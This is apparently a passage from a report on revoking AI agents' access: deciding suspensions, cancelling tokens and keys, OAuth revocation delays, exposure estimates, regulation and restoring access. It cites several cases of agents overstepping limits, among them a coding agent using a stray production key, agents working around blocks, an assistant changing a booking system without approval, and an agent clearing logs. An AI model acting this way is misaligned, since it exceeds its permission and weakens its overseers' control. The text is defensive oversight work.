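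The company removes the stray keys it can find and instructs the agent to stop and ask when a task seems to need another credential. It then tests the repair with 200 new reruns, and the agent never uses the key. This is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true misuse rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the agent came across 1,000 stray keys a month, that could mean 15 misuses. The reruns also cover only one situation, and the agent may behave differently when it finds an open login session instead of a key.

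Here the company should restrict the agent. Because the agent's job is to propose changes, the company can run it on machines with no connection to the live database, and can withhold permission to merge until it passes a wider set of tests. If the agent still tended to use stray keys, it would then do much less harm. Revoking all access would add little safety and take a useful tool from the developers.

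Employers sometimes restrict people in a similar way. In a case that the Department of Defense (2019) published, the government alleged that a system administrator had misused his administrator logins. His employer later relieved him of his administrator duties and removed his access to system accounts after inspections showed repeated failures to follow security rules.

Other facts would have led to other outcomes:

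| Outcome | Facts that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Note the incident | The developer had told the agent to use the key, and it opened no customer records |
| Restrict access | The agent misused the key, but it can do its job without any route to live systems |
| Suspend access | The logs are incomplete, or the reruns are not finished |
| Revoke access | The repaired agent still uses stray keys, or its job requires control of the live database |

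In the last row, doubt about the repair should count against the agent, even though it passed 200 reruns. The job requires control of the live database, which leaves the company without its best safeguard, and the evidence of repair is too weak to make up for that.

Even the mildest outcome can raise the question of who had the right to give permission. In a Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals case, the government alleged that an operations manager had used his employer's network drives without the chief executive's approval. He testified that he had emailed a co-owner to ask for administrator access. Similarly, a developer's permission would excuse the agent only if the developer had authority over the database. If not, the developer's conduct is also a problem for the company.

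### Acts that no explanation would excuse

Pistillo and colleagues want the government to define disqualifying behaviors for AI models in advance. Under a strict version, certain acts would end an agent's access whatever the explanation. US law has a similar rule for people. The Bond Amendment of 2008 prohibits agencies from granting or renewing a clearance for anyone who unlawfully uses controlled drugs, and no official can waive the ban. The law also bars some people from the most sensitive programs, including those who have spent at least a year in prison for a crime, but officials can waive that bar.

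Fixed rules have advantages for agents. They are quick to apply and don't require anyone to work out the agent's motive. They also can't be argued away, which matters because reviewers can be too trusting. Anthropic and some of its monitors at first accepted too much of what its models wrote about simulated targets. An unfair result is also easier to tolerate, because no person loses a career.

Much depends on how the organization defines the act. Even a definition that sounds clear, such as "using a credential that the organization did not issue to the agent", would cover an agent whose developer pasted in a key and told it to continue. The drug ban has caused a similar problem for people. ClearanceJobs pointed out in 2017 that the ban ruled out anyone currently using marijuana to treat a medical condition.

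Harsh rules can also discourage reporting. Some of Jack Teixeira's colleagues held back what they knew because they feared an overreaction. Similarly, a team that relies on an agent might hide a small breach if reporting it meant losing the agent. Banning one configuration also achieves little if the team can replace it with another that differs by one line and has the same fault.

These objections are good ones against a long list of forbidden acts, but weaker against a short list of acts that undermine every later judgement: deleting or altering logs, disabling a monitor, creating spare credentials that would survive a suspension, and continuing after an order to stop. A reviewer can't assess knowledge or recurrence if the agent has erased the record. For other serious acts, a fixed rule could suspend the agent automatically, and the review could then consider the explanation.

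Some agents that broke a rule on the short list would be blameless in the ordinary sense, such as one that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring. Revoking their access would still be reasonable, because the owner could correct the instructions, run new tests and apply again.

An agent's owner should be able to dispute the facts but not offer excuses. People who fall under the drug ban still get the usual review procedures, so they can argue that the allegation is untrue. Likewise, the owner might show that a person or another agent deleted the logs.

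### Who should judge

The team that owns an agent knows what its tasks require, but it also has deadlines that depend on the agent. The administrator's team leaders knew about the changed passwords and did little. A security team has less reason to excuse an agent, but it may undervalue the work that a suspension would stop. It may also want to defend its own investigation.

In *ISCR Case No. 22-02555*, Price (2026) had to resolve a conflict of this kind. Security staff had attributed 12 suspected incidents to a cybersecurity lead at a defense contractor, most of them involving his control of removable media such as discs. Two program managers defended him and believed a security officer had targeted him. Several witnesses described a personality conflict and recalled the officer's remarks about getting clearances revoked, though most had taken the remarks as jokes. Security staff blamed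 the lead's lax attitude to the rules and testified that the officer and others had suffered retaliation for reporting him.

The managers would probably have let the man keep his access, and the security officer would probably have taken it away, whatever the evidence showed. Eric Price, the administrative judge, heard witnesses from both sides over three days and denied the clearance. The decision came in May 2026, more than three years after the statement of reasons and almost five years after the military suspended the man's access to special programs.

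An organization could divide the work on an agent's case in much the same way but finish far sooner. The owning team, the security team or an automatic rule could suspend the agent, and the security team would then investigate. A reviewer outside both teams would decide whether to revoke or restore access, and the owning team could not lift a suspension alone. A small company might use a manager from another product as the reviewer, or pay an outside specialist for the few serious cases. The panel that hears government employees' appeals is a useful model because most of its members come from outside the security field.

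The supplier should give evidence but not decide whether the agent loses access. It knows the model best and can run tests that a customer can't, but it has a product to sell. A language model could help prepare the case, though it might share the agent's blind spots, so a person should sign the decision.

Price's case also shows why an agent should not be able to change the logs by which others will judge it. The cybersecurity lead managed the security of the computer systems and kept the log of media used with them. A security official objected to one person having both roles, because the media custodian is supposed to be a check on people with such privileges. The lead himself had protested against becoming a "single point of failure".

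A decision about an agent's access needs a deadline, because the agent's configuration may no longer exist by the time a slow case ends. A company can rerun an agent hundreds of times in a day or two, so a week should be enough for most cases.

### Should a finding follow the model?

US agencies must record their clearance decisions, including any conditions attached, in shared databases so that other agencies can see them later. But according to ClearanceJobs, an agency does not have to accept a clearance that another agency granted with an exception to the usual standards.

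The same division would work for AI agents. Other organizations should learn the facts but make their own decisions about access. Who should be told about a finding depends on its cause. In the coding case, the stray key was a local problem. But the model used the key after identifying it as a production key, and it could do the same for any customer, so the supplier and other users should be told.

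A useful report would give the model version, the relevant instructions and tools, the situation, and how often the behavior occurred in reruns. It would also describe the repair and how well it worked. Other organizations could then repeat the test on their own configurations. A bare statement that a model "steals credentials" might lead them to stop using a model that is safe in their setting.

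A false report could lose the supplier a lot of business, so the supplier should see the evidence and have a chance to reply, and whoever keeps the shared record should publish corrections. A verdict on one model version should not automatically carry over to the next. The earlier finding is a good reason to repeat the test on the new version, and the new result should then replace the old one.

Since customers and suppliers both have commercial reasons to keep such findings private, voluntary sharing will probably miss many of the worst cases.

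### Legal duties to stop

The EU's AI Act will require some organizations to share findings about an AI system and stop using it. The duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, apply to deployers, the organizations that use AI systems, when the law classifies a system as high-risk. If a deployer has reason to think that using such a system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the supplier, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

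The deployer does not have to prove the danger before it stops. This makes the duty similar to the US rule on doubt, but the duty requires suspension rather than permanent revocation. A supplier that hears from one deployer can also warn others, which would help with the problem of private findings.

These duties are not yet in force. A regulation that the European Union adopted in 2026 set new dates, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the same ones for this article:

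| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The duties will cover most systems already in use on those dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design does not change. Agents' models and tools change often, so deployers and regulators will probably argue about which changes count as significant.

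Many privileged agents will fall outside Article 26. A coding agent at an ordinary software company is not usually a high-risk system, even if it can delete every customer record. European data protection authorities can order a company to stop processing personal data, but only case by case. The US insider threat rules cover people, so they do not require anyone to suspend an agent. The duty to stop an agent like the one that found the key would therefore have to come mainly from the company's own rules or its contracts.

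## What has to be switched off when an agent's access is revoked?

Revoking an agent's access usually takes more than closing one account. The agent may hold several credentials, and it may have started other agents or set up jobs that run without it. Some of its tokens may keep working for an hour or more after the organization cancels them. The damage still possible in that time depends on how fast the agent works and how quickly the revocation reaches every system.

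### From one action to every copy of a model

An organization can withdraw a single action, a role or, at the broadest, a whole model. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "deployer", that many accounts can share.

| What the organization withdraws | What this stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A single request, such as merging a change | The run, in which the agent may try another route |
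| One run | Further steps in that task | Other copies of the agent, commands already sent, and all keys |
| One credential | Use of that key or token, once every service refuses it | The agent's other credentials and anything it created with this one |
| A role | One set of permissions, for every account that has it | Permissions from other roles, and keys that work without a role |
| A configuration | Every copy with that model, instructions and tools | Similar configurations that may have the same fault |
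| Every copy of a model | All agents that run on the model | Their keys, scheduled jobs and merged code |

A company has to withdraw a model and cancel the keys its agents hold as separate steps. If it only stops using the model, those keys are still valid, and the replacement model will probably get the same ones. If it cancels only one key, the model can carry on with another.

Blocking one action is appropriate for a mistake that a system can catch, such as an attempt to merge code without a review. But agents often look for a way around a block, as Anthropic's October 2026 cases showed, so a second attempt during a run is a good reason to end that run. Removing a role quickly takes deployment rights from 50 agents at once, but any human developers who share the role lose those rights too, so agents should have their own roles.

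No level of revocation reverses what an agent has already done. In an August 11 notice, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), discussed an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Cutting off its access would have prevented further bookings, but someone at the gym would still have had to restore the customer's place on the list.

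### A full revocation in order

Suppose a company decides to revoke the access of a coding agent that can merge and deploy code.

The company should first stop the agent's runs by ending the program that sends the model's tool calls to other systems. The agent can then make no new calls, even if its tokens are still valid. This is a large advantage over revoking an employee's access, because an employee can carry on until every account is closed. Stopping the program works only where the company controls it. If a copy runs on a developer's laptop or a supplier's servers, the company may have to rely on cancelling credentials.

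Ending a run does not cancel commands the agent has already sent. A deployment that has begun may continue, and a transfer between two databases may stop with some records in both and others in neither. The team that owns the agent should decide in advance which operations are safe to interrupt and which someone should finish or reverse.

The company next has to cancel the agent's tokens and keys at the services that issued them. If it only deletes a key from the agent's settings, the service will still accept that key from anyone who has a copy. The company should also replace every key the agent read, even if the agent never used it, because a copy may remain in the agent's memory or in a file. The company can find these keys in the agent's trajectories. Opexus closed one Akhter brother's connection but left the other's open, and a company could easily make the same mistake with an agent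 that has a dozen keys.

The agent may also have passed its access on. *A Stolen Token Is Useless. A Stale One Still Works* (Lane, 2026) discusses an essay on this problem by Michał Piszczek. Lane writes that a single session may have obtained further tokens, created a new key, opened a lasting connection or added an administrator. It may also have issued a presigned web address, which carries its own permission and works for anyone who has it. Piszczek argues that an order to "revoke this agent" is ambiguous until the company specifies whether it covers one token, one run, every subagent or everything the run created.

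For a coding agent, it is safest to switch off everything the run created. If the company records each grant of access as it happens, it can trace the tokens that the first credential produced, then whatever those tokens produced, and so on. Without such a record, staff have to search every connected system for accounts and keys that appeared while the agent was active.

The company then removes scheduled jobs and stored secrets. A nightly export that the agent set up may run under the export system's own account, so cancelling the agent's credentials would not stop it. Before deleting such jobs, someone should check what depends on them. Davis Lu's employer triggered his malicious program by disabling his account, and a live system can depend on an agent's account in the same way even if nobody intended harm. The company should also check the agent's memory, because the next agent to use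 it will receive any password it contains or any instruction that an outsider planted there.

Merged code is a harder problem because it runs as part of the company's product, with the product's permissions rather than the agent's. Reviewers should start with changes to login checks, permissions, automated jobs and outside software packages, since these could let someone back in. How far back they go depends on the fault. If a planted instruction caused the trouble on Tuesday, reviewing Tuesday's changes may be enough, but if the model has had the fault all along, they may need to review everything it merged. Undoing all of it is risky because other developers may have built on the same code.

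The company should lock the logs against deletion when it stops the first run, since clearing up the agent's machines could destroy them. Preserving the logs appears late in this sequence only because somebody has to collect them from so many places. The company should also save the exact configuration and memory, because nobody can rerun the incident without them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example of what can go wrong, in which a user asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has broad permission to write files.

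Last, somebody has to take over the unfinished work. A named person should receive a list of open code changes, interrupted operations and promises made to customers. Handing everything to another agent would be quicker, but the revoked agent's notes could pass on the same bad instruction or mistaken plan.

A company can automate most of the first four steps in advance so that they take minutes. Code review and the handover may take days, but they can safely wait if the earlier steps have worked. The exception is any change that could give outsiders access, which needs immediate review.

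### Why a cancelled token can keep working

Many agents get their permissions through OAuth, a standard for letting a program act on somebody's behalf. Booth and colleagues note that OAuth is the main method of authorization in the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools. A central authorization server issues the agent an access token, which the agent presents to each service it uses. The server may also issue a longer-lasting refresh token, used only to obtain new access tokens.

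*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes two common designs for access tokens. One works like a reference number. Each time an agent presents the token, the service queries the authorization server to find out what it permits. The other contains the permissions, an expiry time and a digital signature, so the service can check it without contacting the authorization server.

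Suppose the coding agent receives a self-contained token at 9:00 that expires at 10:00. At 9:05 the company cancels it. At 9:30 the agent presents the token to the code repository, which lets the agent in because the signature is genuine and the token hasn't expired. The signature proves that a trusted server issued the token and that nobody has altered it, but it can't show that the company has since withdrawn permission.

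A confirmation from the authorization server does not prove that the agent's access has ended. The standard has the server return the same success code whether it has just cancelled a token or the token was invalid to begin with. Lodderstedt and colleagues also acknowledge that news of a cancellation may have reached some servers but not others.

The standard was designed for a program that gives up its own tokens, for instance when a user logs out. A security team needs a way to cancel a program's tokens without its cooperation. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a common request that a security tool could send to an authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login before issuing more. An agent could log in again if its stored password or key were still valid, so the company would have to cancel that too.

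### Three ways to shorten the delay

The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire soon. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft NIST report for federal agencies and their cloud suppliers, recommends that access tokens last no more than one hour and suggests considering single-use tokens for high-risk applications. Single-use tokens would suit a coding agent's permission to deploy, since a token that was missed during revocation could then release at most one more change.

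Short access token lifetimes help only if the company also cancels the refresh token. Otherwise the agent can use it to get a new access token whenever the old one expires. If the server can't revoke access tokens, the current one stays valid until it expires, even after the company cancels the refresh token.

A second remedy is to have each service check with a central server before it accepts a request. This can stop an agent almost at once, but it adds a message to every action. If the server fails, the services must either refuse every request or accept requests they can't check. Galluzzo and Regenscheid regard central management as generally more secure, but harder to run across large systems and usually impractical between separate organizations. Services can save the server's answers to reduce traffic, but this brings back some of the delay. A service that asks for updates once a minute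 can keep accepting a revoked permission for up to a minute.

The third remedy is to send a notice when something changes. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a common format for such notices and covers "human or robotic users". A notice can report a revoked session, a changed credential, reduced permissions, or a risk level that has moved between low, medium and high. The company's login system could therefore signal an outside code repository to end an agent's session before its token expires.

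The format was originally designed for human logins, and its standard list of credentials includes passwords, PINs, phone messages and certificates, but not API keys. Two organizations can agree to add API keys. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these notices, but it does not require each product to support every use it lists. A buyer should ask which notices a service accepts and whether it then ends sessions already in progress, because merely recording a notice will not stop an agent.

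Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe a more drastic measure, in which an organization withdraws the cryptographic key its server uses to sign tokens. Services that have the updated list of keys will then reject every token signed with that key. If staff and agents share a signing key, this also locks out the staff. A separate key for agents would let the organization cut off all agents in an emergency without affecting staff.

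Some systems tie a token to a secret held by the program that received it, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it. This protection is worth having, but it doesn't stop an agent whose access the company wants to revoke, because that agent has both the token and the secret.

### How many actions fit into the delay

A simple sum shows what the delay costs:

exposure = actions per minute × (detection delay + decision delay + propagation delay)

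The detection delay runs from the first bad action to the alert. The decision delay is the time someone then takes to order a suspension. The propagation delay runs from that order until the last service refuses the agent's requests.

Suppose an agent takes 4 actions a minute. Its company notices a problem after 30 minutes and takes 10 more to decide to revoke the agent's access. The company can't stop the program directly, and the agent has just received a one-hour token.

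| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Propagation | Actions possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 30 min | 10 min | 60 min | 400 |
| Five-minute token | 30 min | 10 min | 5 min | 180 |
| Five-minute token, automatic suspension | 30 min | 0 min | 5 min | 140 |
| The same, with detection in five minutes | 5 min | 0 min | 5 min | 40 |

The first row is the worst case. If the decision came at a random point in the token's life, the token would have 30 minutes left on average, and the total would be 280 actions.

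Shortening the token's lifetime prevents 220 actions, while removing the decision delay by suspending the agent automatically prevents only 40. The shorter lifetime is also the easier choice because it doesn't suspend any agent by mistake, whereas automatic suspension acts on every false alarm. Automatic suspension may still be worthwhile if each of those 40 actions could expose a customer's records, particularly if it pauses one run instead of every copy of the agent.

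With a five-minute token, most of the remaining actions happen before the problem is detected. Replacing the token with a perfect central check would prevent only 20 more actions, whereas detecting the problem 25 minutes sooner would prevent 100. A company that has already shortened its tokens' lifetimes should probably spend on monitoring next.

The rate of actions matters as much as the delay. If 50 active copies share a fault, 400 possible actions become 20,000. In Piszczek's extreme example, a system accepts 100 actions a second and a token lasts 15 minutes. This allows 90,000 actions, though engineers would normally call the token short-lived. Limiting how many requests an agent may make each minute reduces the exposure even if nothing else improves.

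Piszczek uses a similar sum but starts counting at the decision to revoke. The first arrangement in the table then allows 240 actions, because the 160 before the decision are left out. This is a fair test of the revocation system but would make the organization as a whole look better than it is. He also multiplies the total by the average irreversible harm per action, which is sensible in principle but very hard to estimate.

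Without an estimate of harm, reading a file and deleting a database count equally in the sum. No realistic revocation system could have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS in time. For actions like that, the company needs a limit that applies beforehand, such as a person's approval or a delay during which someone can cancel.

A company can measure its propagation delay. Piszczek suggests issuing a test credential, using it on every route into the company's systems, revoking it, and continuing to send requests until every route rejects them. The testers then try the refresh token, delegated tokens, open connections and queued jobs. They repeat the test under faulty conditions, such as a lost revocation notice or a server that has just restarted. The slowest route's delay is the result that matters, because an average can hide a system that never received notice of the revocation.

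### What governments recommend

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026) announced it for the United States. Its recommendations on access closely fit the problems above.

The agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic identity and an entry in a trusted registry. Organizations should compare the registry with the agents actually running and refuse any agent or key that isn't listed. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. When one agent delegates access to another, the grant should expire at a set time and leave a record, which would make the third step of a revocation much easier.

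The agencies also warn about outdated permissions. In one of their scenarios, a customer support agent checks its access once, at startup, and then relies on the saved result. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's tools can use that result to reach account functions that should require a fresh check. The agencies therefore recommend verifying identity and authorization centrally for each request. They also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, preventing agents from writing to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete a log.

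This is good advice, but the agencies don't set a target for how quickly a revocation should take effect. An organization could follow every recommendation about registries and still not know whether its slowest service takes five seconds or five hours to cut off an agent. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company whose coding agent deploys to customers is well outside that advice, so it should treat the other recommendations as a minimum.

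NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Booth and colleagues ask how organizations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, but do not answer the question. One standard they are considering is the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, which organizations already use to create and remove accounts across many services. It might let a company remove an agent everywhere with one instruction, though it would not end actions already under way. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples built in its laboratories.

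The first version of the project will cover agents inside an enterprise and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources. This is a reasonable place to start, since a company has more control over its own systems. Revocation is harder when a partner's agent holds the access, because the company can block the agent from its systems but can't stop the agent from running.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid are more specific. Their draft requires login systems to notify every connected system of a revocation, but they concede that cutting off all the access tokens that stem from one compromised identity may be "extremely complicated if not technically impossible" where services check tokens independently. They ask suppliers to tell agencies how far revocation reaches, and agencies to assess the remaining risk. Private companies would do well to ask their suppliers for the same information before signing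 a contract.

### Credentials that nobody owns

An organization can revoke only the credentials it knows about. An orphaned credential still works, although nobody is responsible for it. Agents can leave many such credentials behind, because teams often create an agent for a short task and give it a key with no end date. NIST points out that people commonly deploy short-lived agents without equally short-lived credentials. Agents on employees' own machines are also hard to include in a central inventory, which makes the problem worse.

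The number of orphaned and shared identities is uncertain. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite ratios of machine to human identities as high as 144 to 1, but these don't show how many are orphaned or shared. NIST describes both problems without giving figures. The 2005 sabotage study found both among human insiders, but it covered only people who attacked their employers, so it gives no rate for ordinary accounts, let alone for agents.

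A company can get a better number from its own records by listing every key that its services accept, every agent in its registry and every agent that is running. A key without a registered owner is a candidate for cancellation. If two agents use the same key, the company should give each its own. When nobody knows what a key is for, the company should first check that no critical system depends on it. It can then disable the key for a week and see what breaks before deleting it, which is safer than leaving it in place.

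A more thorough solution is to leave agents with no access between tasks. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this zero standing privilege. A system grants access when a task needs it and withdraws it when the task ends, so few credentials can be orphaned. But the system that grants access becomes very powerful, and a company that revokes an agent's access has to make sure this system won't issue the agent a new credential for the next task.

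### Two withdrawals that reached far beyond one agent

The wider a withdrawal, the more harmless work it stops. Two cases from 2026 show very different ways of going wide.

On October 9, Anthropic announced that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The models otherwise stayed in use. This narrower step was easier to justify than a complete shutdown, because the unintended actions had required access to real websites, and an evaluation can often use a copy of a website instead.

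The suspension probably has a drawback, since a model may recognize a test more easily when the websites are copies. It also doesn't cover everything, because some of the October cases came from Anthropic's ordinary internal use of Claude. Cutting the connection still seems right while Anthropic works out which evaluations need it, because no customer is waiting for the result of an evaluation and the company had already seen that instructions and assumed isolation were not enough.

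The other withdrawal removed whole models. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A company with a million runs a month on one of them would have had to move, postpone or do by hand about 630,000 runs.

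An order of this kind reaches every copy quickly, a great advantage if the danger lies in the model itself. But it also stops configurations that were safe because they had few permissions. It doesn't change the customers' own systems, where agents' keys still work, scheduled jobs still run, and any faults in the tools remain.

An order to stop using a model can create a new risk, because many companies would switch their agents to another model within hours. The new configuration often has the old one's full access but hasn't been through the same tests. A company can prepare by testing a second model in advance and giving it fewer permissions at first. Some work might stop for a few days, but that is better than letting an untested agent deploy code because its predecessor was allowed to.

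In both cases, the amount of disruption depended heavily on what could replace the thing withdrawn. Evaluators can replace some websites with copies. A business that has built its daily work around one model may have no replacement ready, which gives it a strong reason to resist a suspension even when the evidence supports one. Keeping a tested fallback makes it easier to act on a real warning.

### Conditions for restoring access

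A suspension can end as soon as the facts prove harmless, but restoring access after a revocation takes a new decision.

Before it restores anything, a company should be able to confirm that:

- a reviewer outside the owning team has approved the decision, and a named person is responsible for the agent
- the cause is known and repaired, or the new permissions are too narrow for it to do serious harm
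- every credential that the agent held or read has been cancelled, and the agent will receive new ones
- the old credentials fail on every route into the company's systems
- the repaired configuration has passed reruns of the original incident and of similar situations

The third condition, issuing new credentials, is the easiest to skip because switching the old account back on takes only a minute. But that restores everything that used to work, including any copy of a key that the investigation missed. New credentials take more work because someone has to enter them in each connected system. Entering them also shows which systems the agent needs.

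Permissions can then return in stages. The six agencies recommend increasing an agent's access and independence gradually when it is first deployed, and reducing them after failures. The same method suits an agent that is regaining access. The coding agent might first get permission to read the repository, then to propose changes, then to merge them after a further period under review, and finally to deploy.

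Each stage needs a minimum number of clean runs as well as a date. The company can calculate that number the same way as for the tests before access is granted. A run should count only if it gave the agent a chance to repeat the fault. For example, if the agent misused a stray key, testers may have to plant stray keys in the runs.

A model that returns after its supplier or a government withdrew it should go through the same stages, because the supplier may have changed its safeguards in the meantime. Each restored permission should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. If the company finds that the agent does its job well by proposing changes, and that a developer can deploy them in a few minutes, it doesn't need to restore the last permission.
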